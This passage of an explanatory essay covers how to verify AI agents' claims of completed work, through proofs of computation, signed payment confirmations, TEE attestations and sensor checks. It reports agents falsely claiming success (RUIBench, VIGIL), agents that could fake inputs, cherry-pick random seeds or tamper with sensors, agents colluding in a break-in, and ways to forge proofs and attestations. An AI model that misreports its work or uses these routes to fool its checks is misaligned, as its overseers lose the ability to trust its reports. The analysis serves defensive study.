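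More hardware can shorten the wait. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that separate machines can work on all the layers at once, though this doesn't reduce the total work. Each layer's proof takes up a few kilobytes, and hashes link each layer's output to the next layer's input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also found that, with larger proofs, systems run out of memory before data transfer speed becomes the limit.

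Another option is to check only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds to check zkLLM's proof. With any such spot check, however, a provider could falsify one value and compute everything after it correctly, leaving a single inconsistency that is detected only if the check covers that point.

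Proofs for ordinary programs are closer to everyday use. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation published a post on proving that the Ethereum blockchain's transactions had run correctly. According to the post, which ETHPanda translated in *zkEVM 竞速结束*, the time to make a proof had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and the cost 45-fold. An agent hired to run a fixed program could use this kind of proof today if the program is small enough.

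### How proof-of-learning failed

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check training that takes less computation than a cryptographic proof, which was not yet practical even for small models. Whoever trains the model saves its weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the training data used in each interval. A verifier reruns a few of these intervals and compares the results with the saved weights. The comparison has to allow small differences because the same training step can give slightly different results on different hardware.

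Jia and colleagues claimed that forging such a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. They considered four kinds of forgery: recreating the original log, building a different valid log for the same model, building an invalid log that still passes verification, and building a valid log for a slightly altered model. They counted a forgery as successful only if it took less computation than honest training.

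Within months, Zhang and colleagues found such an attack. They started with a finished model and adjusted the training data until the data seemed to produce it. The allowance for small differences helped, because the forged steps only had to be approximately right.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes cheaper attacks. To save work, the verifier might check only the *Q* largest of the *s* weight changes in each pass through the training data. A cheat can then do real training for those *Q* intervals and make up smaller changes for the rest. If each interval contains *k* training steps, the average cost per interval is

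3*kQ*/*s* + 1

forward passes. Honest training costs about 3*k*, because each step takes about as much work as three forward passes. With *k* = 100, *s* = 10 and *Q* = 2, the forgery costs 61 forward passes per interval instead of 300.

Checking every interval would stop this attack, but the verifier would then have to repeat the whole training. More fundamentally, the claim rested mostly on experiments with known forgery methods, which couldn't rule out a method needing less computation.

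*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes that cheats are rational and aims to make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible. The earlier condition for honest work applies here too, so an agent that gains more from a forged log than the designers expected may still cheat.

### Whether AI weakens the hardness assumptions

The assumptions behind cryptographic proofs have survived far more scrutiny than proof-of-learning did. But AI models are now finding new attacks on cryptography, and a capable agent could in principle use one to forge a proof.

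Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks that researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other applied to a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

In November, Anthropic published results on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Many systems designed to withstand quantum computers depend on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Some use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make them more efficient but may help attackers. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems, with a running time that grows much more slowly than exponentially as the structured pieces get larger.

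*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, explains why this doesn't break the current standards. The algorithm's running time is roughly *n* raised to the power of log *n* times a factor that grows with *k*, where *n* is the size of each structured piece and *k* reflects the number of pieces. If that factor were 1, then *n* = 256, the size the standards use, would give about 2⁶⁴ operations, which might be a threat. But the algorithm needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the weakest versions of the standards, many more than older attacks need. The standards also increase security by adding pieces, not by enlarging them, so the algorithm's main advantage doesn't directly apply.

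The attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, NIST's two structured-lattice standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. After assessing the research, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. However, CIRG expects improvements to the attack, though it is unclear whether they will ever matter in practice.

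The same assessment mentions another failed assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve in the worst case. OpenAI had refuted it, and researchers then used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers.

Other discoveries may matter more for short proofs. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. Three days earlier, US officials had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

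The companies didn't name the weakened systems. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda tried to identify them from a list of methods that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a type of equation behind many digital signatures, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. This was not an official finding. The NSA's list also included *pairings*, operations on special elliptic curves that many short-proof systems use.

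*Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports a December 6 warning that fits that reading. The foundation told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money because today's computers could attack the service's cryptography. Tornado Cash lets people deposit digital currency and later withdraw it elsewhere, using a short pairing-based proof that they made a deposit. Someone who could forge that proof could take other people's money. The foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe.

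Other short proofs depend on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, and none of these announcements reports an attack on the hash functions they use. But in its December 2025 post, the Ethereum Foundation warned that researchers had disproved some mathematical conjectures behind these proofs. As a result, according to ETHPanda's translation, a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. Forging a proof would then take about a million times less work than advertised, though still about 2⁸⁰ attempts. The foundation wants systems to reach 128 bits without relying on unproven conjectures of this kind.

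A broken cryptographic assumption does less damage to old proofs than to old encrypted messages. An attacker can store an encrypted message and decrypt it years later, but a proof only has to resist forgery until the verifier has checked it. It is hard to know whether the proof was secure at that time because, as the joint statement points out, the newly found weaknesses have always existed. An agent capable of finding one could use it before anyone else knew about it.

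Freivalds' check and live sumchecks avoid this risk because they don't depend on any hardness assumption. A company that needs a proof others can recheck could require two proofs based on different mathematics. CIRG similarly recommends that encryption systems combine schemes with different foundations and make each one easy to replace. A second proof would add to the already large amount of computing that proving requires.

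### What a proof of computation leaves out

The software around a proof can be wrong even when the mathematics is secure. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a flaw that their AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, a system that runs programs and proves what they did. The library was supposed to check equations involving pairings, but it accepted a helper value from the prover without fully checking it, so a dishonest prover could make any false equation pass. OpenVM's proving system worked correctly, and could produce a valid proof that the program had accepted an equation it should have rejected. Every program that uses the library relies on it being correct. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

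An agent can also fake the inputs. If a company asks it to collect temperature readings and calculate a trend, the agent can invent the readings and prove that it calculated their trend correctly. The proof is strongest when the company supplies the data and the proof is tied to exactly that data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* likewise explains that, for AI models, a proof certifies the requested work only if it covers the right model, input and computation together.

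Random numbers are also inputs. Suppose an agent runs a simulation to estimate whether a new product will make a profit, and chooses the starting value for the random numbers. It can run the simulation 1,000 times, pick the most favorable result and prove that this one run was correct. The company can prevent this by choosing the starting value itself.

The proof also can't show that the program was worth running. A simulation with an unrealistic model of customers gives the same misleading forecast whether or not someone has proved that it ran. If the agent also wrote the program, it might have written one that always prints 0.7314, and it could prove with very little computation that it had run that program correctly.

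The same limit applies to proofs of a model's output. A provider could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular model, given a customer's complaint, wrote "I have processed your refund." The customer would still have to check their bank account to find out whether the message was true.

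## Payments and remote machines: confirmation signed by a third party

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay invoice 1187, a supplier's bill for $4,200, and the agent reports that it has paid. Someone who can see the bank accounts has to confirm that the supplier received the money, because no proof about a computation can show this. An *attestation* is a signed statement by a party other than the agent, and its value depends on who makes it and how it reaches the grader.

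### Four kinds of evidence for one payment

An agent can say it made a payment whether or not it did, and a screenshot of the bank's website adds little evidence. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) point out in *DECO* that screenshots are easy to forge, and describe a way to prove what a website showed someone.

A confirmation email from the bank is better evidence, but an agent that forwards it can change the amount first. The company's bookkeeper can avoid this by logging in to the bank and looking up the payment, because the agent never handles that evidence. An agent needs only level 2 access to fake the message, the screenshot or the forwarded email, but to fake what the bookkeeper sees it needs level 6 access, meaning access to the bank or to the bookkeeper's account.

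The bank's record confirms the amount, date and receiving account, but the agent making the payment types the reference line, so "Invoice 1187" there only repeats the agent's claim. An agent could send $4,200 to the wrong account under the right reference, so the bookkeeper should compare the account number with one the supplier gave the company earlier.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature lets a confirmation pass through the agent without the agent being able to change it undetected. The bank keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It computes a signature from the confirmation's text and the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If the agent changes a single digit of the confirmation, the check fails. To sign a new text, the agent would need the private key or a way to break the cryptography, which is unlikely, though AI has recently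 made it less so for some methods.

A receipt with a genuine signature can still be misleading. If the company also paid this supplier $4,200 last month, the agent can submit the old receipt as proof of the new payment, and the signature will be valid.

A common defense is a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that the company picks and the bank includes in the signed text. *RFC 9334*, an IETF internet standard on signed evidence about computers, explains that a matching nonce shows the signature is newer than the nonce, but warns that the signed information may be much older than the signature. For example, the agent could ask the bank about last month's payment and pass on today's nonce, and the bank would truthfully confirm the old payment with a fresh signature.

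The confirmation therefore has to be specific to the task as well as recent. It should include the payment date, the receiving account and the bank's transaction number. The company should also keep a list of the transaction numbers it has accepted. Otherwise, an agent with two $4,200 invoices from the same supplier could pay one and use the receipt for both.

### Why a saved web session doesn't convince anyone else

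An agent that pays through an ordinary website has only a record of an encrypted session. This record can't replace a signature from the bank. The agent can't impersonate the bank when the session starts, but both sides then hold the same keys, so the agent could forge the bank's messages in the record. The bank could sign every page it sends, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this would require changes to each website.

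The connection uses TLS, the protocol behind "https". At the start, the bank proves its identity with a signature, and the two sides agree on secret keys for the session. After that, each message carries a code computed with a shared key, much like the HMACs behind ExploitGym's flags. The agent can trust an incoming message because only the bank has the same key. But an outsider can't tell whether the bank or the agent wrote it, so the agent could replace "Pending" with "Completed", compute a matching code and present the message as the bank's reply.

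DECO prevents this by keeping part of the key from the agent until it is too late to forge anything. It brings in a third party, the *verifier*, and works roughly as follows:

1. The agent and the verifier set up the connection together. To the bank, they look like one ordinary customer.
2. The bank gets the whole key for the codes, while the agent and the verifier each get a share that is useless alone.
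3. The two use their shares in a joint calculation to send the agent's request, without revealing the shares to each other.
4. When the bank replies, the agent commits to the reply, which means that it can no longer change it.
5. The verifier reveals its share, and the agent uses the full key to prove that the codes are right.

One share alone reveals nothing about the key. Suppose keys are numbers from 0 to 99 and the bank's key, 57, is split into the shares 81 and 76, which add up to 157, or 57 after dropping the hundreds. To an agent that knows only 81, all 100 keys are still equally likely. Real keys have far too many possible values to guess.

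The agent can then reveal only the relevant part of the page, or prove a statement about the page without revealing any of it. But an agent that chooses what to reveal could quote out of context. If the page lists a failed payment of $4,200 and a completed payment of $90, the agent could reveal just "$4,200" and "Completed". DECO therefore also requires proof that each fragment comes from the right place on the page. In tests over a long-distance connection, setting up the session took 2.85 seconds and sending the request took 2.52 seconds. Proofs for three sample applications took another 3 to 13 seconds.

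### When the notary helps the agent cheat

TLSNotary, a project of the Ethereum Foundation, uses a similar method and lists proof of a bank transfer among its applications. The verifier can be a *notary*, an outside service that helps run the connection without seeing its contents and then signs the result. The agent can show the signed record to anyone, but only people who trust the notary have reason to believe it.

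If the notary colludes with the agent, together they have both shares of the key, so they can forge any reply and the notary can sign it. Because the signature is valid, nobody can detect the fraud from it. The simplest protection is for the company to act as the verifier itself. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, this is enough to rule out collusion in that version of the protocol, though the company must still make sure it is connected to the real bank.

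A company that can't take part in the session can require several notaries. If all five have to sign, one honest notary is enough to stop a forgery, but one offline notary also blocks an honest agent. Zhang and colleagues mention requiring a majority instead, but then three dishonest notaries could forge a record. Either way, the company has to choose the notaries in advance, because TLSNotary's software is public and an agent that could choose them might run all five itself.

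TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, not the newer TLS 1.3. The method also depends on the notary's software being secure, and the project has retired its older software because of a security flaw.

### A signed report from a processor

A processor can do part of the notary's job. Many server processors have a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE lets different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data. Even on a machine that the company doesn't control, a TEE can run a small program that logs in to the bank, looks up the payment for invoice 1187 and returns the result.

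The company needs evidence that the machine ran this program and not one that always prints "paid". It gets this evidence through *remote attestation*:

1. The company sends the machine a fresh random challenge.
2. The processor computes a *measurement*, which is a hash of the program it has loaded.
3. The program supplies a hash of its output, in this case the payment record.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the challenge and the output's hash with a key that the agent can't read.
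5. The company checks the signature, the challenge and a certificate from the processor's maker, which shows that the key belongs to a genuine processor.
6. It compares the measurement with the value it expects for the program it has reviewed.

If the agent changes one line of the program, the measurement no longer matches. Under the IETF's standard, the program must not be able to tamper with the part of the machine that measures it, or use that part's signing key. Otherwise, the program could vouch for itself, like an agent that signs its own results.

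As with a cryptographic proof, the program can still be wrong. If it counts a scheduled payment as completed, the processor will produce a valid attestation for an incorrect result.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to safety tests of AI models. The model's owner doesn't want to hand over the model, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the owner could train on them. Both check the attestation of an empty TEE, then send it their encrypted files. The TEE runs the test and publishes an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer later uses the model in a TEE, another attestation ties the question and answer to the same model and its test result, so the owner can't secretly switch to a different model after the audit.

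The prototype tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version could reduce the overhead to about five times. That would be far less than that of the cryptographic proofs described above, but everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker.

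The TEE can attest that it made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two would get the same result. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the TEE, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on a graphics processor.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply. More attacks followed in 2026, including two that needed no physical access.

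| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM (2025) | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Reading protected data |
| WireTap (2025) | The inside of the server | Up to $1,000 | Reading protected data on Intel servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The inside of the server and control of its software | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestations |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the server's software | No special equipment | Forged AMD attestations |
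| Mior (September 2026) | Control of the server's software | No special equipment | Forged AMD attestations |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One short visit and control of the server's software | $159 | Forged Intel attestations |

KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, gives its price, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives WireTap's. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier estimates for such equipment ran to about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts and extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They also passed off an attestation from another computer's Nvidia graphics processor as their own.

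In response, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues argue that the makers' assumptions don't match actual use, because many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust whoever runs the machine. Schnabl and colleagues, for example, relied on encrypted memory to keep out physical attackers. Their prototype used Amazon's hardware, which none of these attacks targeted, but they describe the design as compatible with the affected Intel and AMD systems.

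The makers' reply doesn't cover software-only attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the Fabricked attack lets a malicious cloud host forge attestations with a 100% success rate. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second way to do this. These AMD processors are supposed to protect against malicious hosts.

The DDRop attack needs someone to install a small device. A technician could do this in minutes, or someone could tamper with the server before delivery (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). After that, the attacker works entirely through software. The attacker's own machine could then pass the check as if it were a trusted one, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

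An agent can't open a server, but it may not need to if someone else has already extracted a signing key from one. Chuang and colleagues could use the key they extracted to sign false attestations on any processor. Any agent that obtains a copy of such a key over the network can do the same, which lowers the access needed from level 6 to level 5. The forgeries work until the maker discovers the theft and revokes the key.

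### Which machine, and where

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the problem in current processors with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware and suggests checking who looks after the machine. Ordinary attestation shows which program is running but not where. In Sakurai's design, a data center's operator signs the unique ID number of each processor it owns. A customer then takes about 5 milliseconds to check that the number in the attestation is on a signed certificate.

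Intel is working on something similar. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Such statements make physical attacks harder, but only if the owner guards its buildings and staff well. The customer must therefore again trust whoever runs the machine, which many services adopted TEEs to avoid.

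Knowing that a genuine machine exists also doesn't show that the customer is connected to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. None prevented an attack in which a customer checks a legitimate server but ends up sending encrypted data to a malicious one. The affected systems included one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages. The attestation is genuine but concerns a different machine, a problem similar to that of the old payment receipt.

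Sakurai is more optimistic, arguing that a well-designed connection fails in this way only if a secret key leaks, and that under certain assumptions leaking the key takes a physical attack. If so, proof that the machine is in a well-guarded building would protect against both problems. But those assumptions exclude unknown flaws in the protected system itself, and Fabricked and Mior show that such flaws can matter.

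### What makes a third party independent

A second signature on the agent's claim adds little evidence if the signer only repeats what the agent reported. To be useful, a third party needs to observe the facts independently and sign with a key that the agent can't access. It also shouldn't gain anything from a false statement.

The bank does well on all three counts. It has its own ledger and keys, and little reason to lie about a $4,200 payment. The supplier may be an even better source, because if it falsely confirms that the company has paid invoice 1187, it will have trouble demanding the $4,200 later. This makes its receipt a costly signal in the sense used earlier. A supplier's claim that the money has not arrived is weaker evidence, because the supplier might gain from being paid twice. The simulated phone customers in τ²-bench could also see the result for themselves, which may be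 why false reports made up only 3% of failures there.

Companies often have a second instance of the same model check the first, but this check can fail in three ways. If the second instance sees only the first one's message and screenshot, it can't observe for itself whether the task was done. If both run under the same user account, the first may be able to read the second's signing key. And if training rewarded the model for closing tasks, both instances may be biased toward approval.

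As with Lean's kernels, a second check helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If 10% of an agent's payment reports are false and an independent checker misses 10% of those, only 1% of all reports are both false and approved. If the checker is a copy of the agent that draws the same wrong conclusion from the same evidence, the share may be close to 10%.

Subagents pose a similar problem, because the main agent often has only their reports to go on. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

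Rewarding instances separately may not make them independent, since some agents in the Hugging Face break-in put their own tasks at risk to help the others. A second instance is a more useful checker if it has its own read-only bank login, keeps its key on a separate machine and earns its reward by finding false reports. For a single invoice, an ordinary program would do the same job by comparing the amount, date and account number with the bank's record, and the agent couldn't talk it into approving.

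### How an outside check becomes an inside one

Whether a confirmation is independent also depends on what the agent can access, and agents that handle payments often need broad access. An agent that manages the company's email can delete the bank's notice that a payment failed. An agent that can add users to the company's bank account can create a second login and approve its own payments. An agent that can edit supplier records can replace a supplier's phone number, so a bookkeeper who calls to ask about an invoice reaches someone else. In each case the company still appears to have an outside check, but the agent controls part of it.

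If the company's software signs approved payments with a key stored in a file that the agent can read, the agent can sign approvals itself. Moving the key to a separate device stops the agent from copying it, but the agent can still get a false approval signed if the device signs whatever it receives. The device or a person has to check each payment before the device signs it.

The agent can also influence the person who confirms a payment, sometimes without meaning to deceive anyone. It might write to an accounts clerk, "I've paid invoice 1187, please confirm for our records." If the clerk replies "Confirmed" without checking the bank account, the company has a genuine statement from an employee whose only source is the agent. The reply is independent evidence only if the clerk looks up the payment before answering.

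## Physical tasks: photographs, cameras and sensors

A clerk can check a payment in the bank's records, but to check whether a meal is on a doorstep or a robot has folded a shirt, someone has to go and look, or a camera or other sensor has to record the scene. An agent may then be able to change the data, the sensor or the scene itself.

### The delivery photograph

Food-delivery companies often ask drivers to photograph orders they leave at a customer's door. Such a photo used to be close to an index, a signal that can't be faked because of what causes it. By far the easiest way to get a picture of a meal outside a particular door was to take the meal there. Image generators now offer an easy way to make that picture without delivering the meal.

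In late December 2025, Byrne Hobart, a writer in Austin, Texas, wrote that a driver for the delivery company DoorDash had accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted an AI-generated image of it at the front door, according to Dataconomy's *DoorDash bans driver for using AI generated delivery photo* (2026). Hobart posted the image alongside a picture of the real door. The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* notes that the fake roughly matched the door's leaded glass, tiled porch and doormat, but its flat lighting and airbrushed look showed that it wasn't real. Hobart suspected that the driver had based the fake on DoorDash's photos of earlier deliveries to that door.

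Hobart admitted that the post would be easy to fake. But ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026) adds that a second Austin customer reported the same trick by a driver with the same display name. Small's *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (2026) reports that DoorDash investigated, banned the driver and refunded Hobart. One case can't show how common such images are, and fake deliveries are older than AI-generated images. In May 2025, Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) covered the guilty plea of a former driver whose group got DoorDash to pay for deliveries that never happened.

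The driver supplied the file that DoorDash checked, so faking the delivery needed only level 2 access on the scale above. An AI agent that hires a courier or controls a delivery robot could do the same. Hobart caught the fake by waiting at the door for the food. The timestamps were also suspicious, since nobody can collect and deliver a meal in a moment.

### What a signed photograph shows

Some cameras can digitally sign photos as they take them, using a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature covers the image and details such as the time and the camera model. Editing software that supports the standard can add a signed record of later changes.

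A valid signature shows that a device with the right key signed the image and that nobody has altered it since. If DoorDash had accepted only photos signed by a camera, the driver could not simply have uploaded an AI-generated image. But a missing signature proves little, because many cameras don't sign their photos and many websites remove the signed record.

The signature also can't show that the scene was real. The driver could have displayed the AI image on a large screen and photographed it, and the camera would have signed that photo. This is level 6 on the access scale because the driver has to stage something in front of the sensor, but it takes only a minute and a second device, so fakes that require high access aren't always difficult. A depth sensor could detect a flat screen, but the driver could then photograph a real bag on a similar doorstep. A signed location would help, unless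 the driver's phone gave the camera a false one.

Cameras can also sign images they shouldn't. In 2025, a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture from a camera without C2PA if the user loaded it in multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

A delivery company can instead give the customer a random code to pass to the driver at the door. A single guess at a four-digit code has a one-in-10,000 chance of success. A correct code is better evidence than a photo that the driver met the customer, but the driver could still phone the customer and talk them into reading it out.

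Even a genuine photo of the right meal at the right door doesn't prove that the driver left it there, because the driver can put the bag down, photograph it and take it away again.

### Robots that report success

An image can mislead even when the photographer is honest. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to compare short videos of its behavior. The hand instead learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

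Current agents control robots much more capably than earlier ones, but their reports are still unreliable. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as inserting a graphics card and using a balance to find a fake coin. The agents saw camera images and readings from the robot, and decided for themselves when they had finished. A separate program then scored the logged movements, much as a state check does in software, without telling the agent the result.

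| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that ended in a claim of completion | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims of completion that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs that ended in a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognized from the final images | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The last two rows come from a later analysis of 23 of the tasks. Claude Code's claims of completion were true 74% of the time, while the first three rows imply that it succeeded in about 70% of all runs. The figures for Codex are 78% and 72%, so an operator could learn very little from either agent's claim of completion.

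The agents often had the evidence they needed. The fresh judge saw only images the agent had already received, and for Codex the judge was the same model without the earlier conversation. More cameras would not have helped in those cases, because the agent hadn't made good use of the images it had. The detection rates cover only false claims, so they don't measure how often the judge would have doubted a real success.

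Bai and colleagues also tried checking each grasp and placement. Telling the agent about failed actions reduced the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0%, but didn't make the robot more successful. A robot can complete every step and still fail the task. Using a real arm, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them and wrongly declared the task finished.

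Letting Claude Code combine movements in short programs, instead of commanding one movement at a time, raised its success rate from 57.8% to 75.6%. It also raised the share of failed runs with a completion claim from 71.1% to 86.4%. Because fewer runs failed, false claims still fell from 30% to 21% of all runs.

VIGIL, the test in *Done, But Not Sure*, gives agents less help. They move through simulated houses, see one first-person image per step and receive no confirmation that an action worked. Each agent must end its run with a report, such as "success", "open" or "off", which a program checks against the simulator's hidden state. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a false report in 69.9% of the 1,000 runs, GPT-5.4 in 54.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%. Across ten models, 65–88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress.

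Some agents reached the goal but didn't report it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of those it ran out of steps without reporting anything. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that a robot has failed.

When the researchers told agents about blocked paths and objects out of reach, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its rate of successful runs with a correct report rose by only 0.9 points, partly because more runs ended without a report. These models are older than those in RUIBench and the tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable.

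Both tests can check reports automatically because a simulator stores the position of every object. Bai and colleagues needed a human operator to judge success in the 650 runs on a real robot arm. Without an operator, the grader depends on sensors, which a capable agent might learn to manipulate.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explore this problem with a thought experiment. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has so many moving parts that its owner can't operate them well, so an AI system does:

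1. A model predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions.
2. People rate predicted videos by whether the diamond looks safe, and another model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The system searches for the actions with the best predicted rating and carries them out.

People can follow a simple plan, such as closing a door on a thief, but they can judge a very complicated plan only by the resulting video. If the plan replaces the diamond with a good fake, the video looks the same as if the diamond were safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a cruder example, in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. People rate all these outcomes equally highly, so the search does not favor the plan that protects the diamond.

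One response is to ask the AI whether the diamond is really there. The prediction model may contain the answer, since predicting the video correctly could require it to represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues consider training a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions. They want its answers to reflect what the model represents about the room, but it could instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. The two kinds of reporter give different answers only when the tampering fools people, so training on cases where people know the truth may produce either one.

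Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines another approach, which is to test whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. This assumes that a computer can tell the normal reason from tampering. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the difficulty with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, you pick another number *a* and check whether *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, whatever *a* is. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Better tests can tell 561 from a prime, but someone who knew only Fermat's test would have no obvious way to find them. The post gives about a 20% chance that some general rule about computers being able to tell such causes apart is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering.

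### What more sensors achieve

The owner could also install more cameras, including some that watch each other. Suppose protecting the diamond takes the system 100 units of effort and fooling one camera takes 15. Tampering with a single camera takes much less effort than protecting the diamond, but fooling seven cameras separately takes 105 units, which is more. In the earlier condition for honest work, each camera that must be fooled separately adds 15 to *F*, the effort of faking.

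But the advantage is narrow. If a skilled thief increases the effort needed to protect the diamond to 200 units, the owner needs 14 cameras to make tampering harder than protection. If a better AI can fool each camera with 10 units of effort instead of 15, the owner needs 11 cameras even for the original task. If protecting the diamond is impossible, extra cameras can deter tampering only by making it take more effort than the gain is worth to the system.

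Christiano and colleagues favor having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because sensors may stop protecting the diamond once an AI can carry out sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. A person who visits the vault is a particularly useful sensor, but in their worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

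*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault in short computer programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond, and three measurements check its contents: the greatest shine, the greatest hardness and a text description. In one example, the diamond disappears, but all three measurements look normal because a rock of equal hardness replaces it and other code fixes the shine and description at the expected values. The researchers built four such datasets, in which a detector had to separate real successes from fakes without access to the true outcomes during training. Their methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the performance a detector could achieve.

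### True and observed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical account of the problem. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

Each situation, or *state*, *s* has a true reward *r*(*s*) between 0 and 1. The robot observes

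*o*(*s*) = *Cₛ*(*r*(*s*)),

where *Cₛ* describes how the sensor changes the reward in that state. If the sensor works, *Cₛ* leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1.

Without limits on *Cₛ*, the robot can't learn the true rewards. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward *r* is replaced by 1 − *r* and the sensor's errors make the observed rewards the same. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so if it averages 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other.

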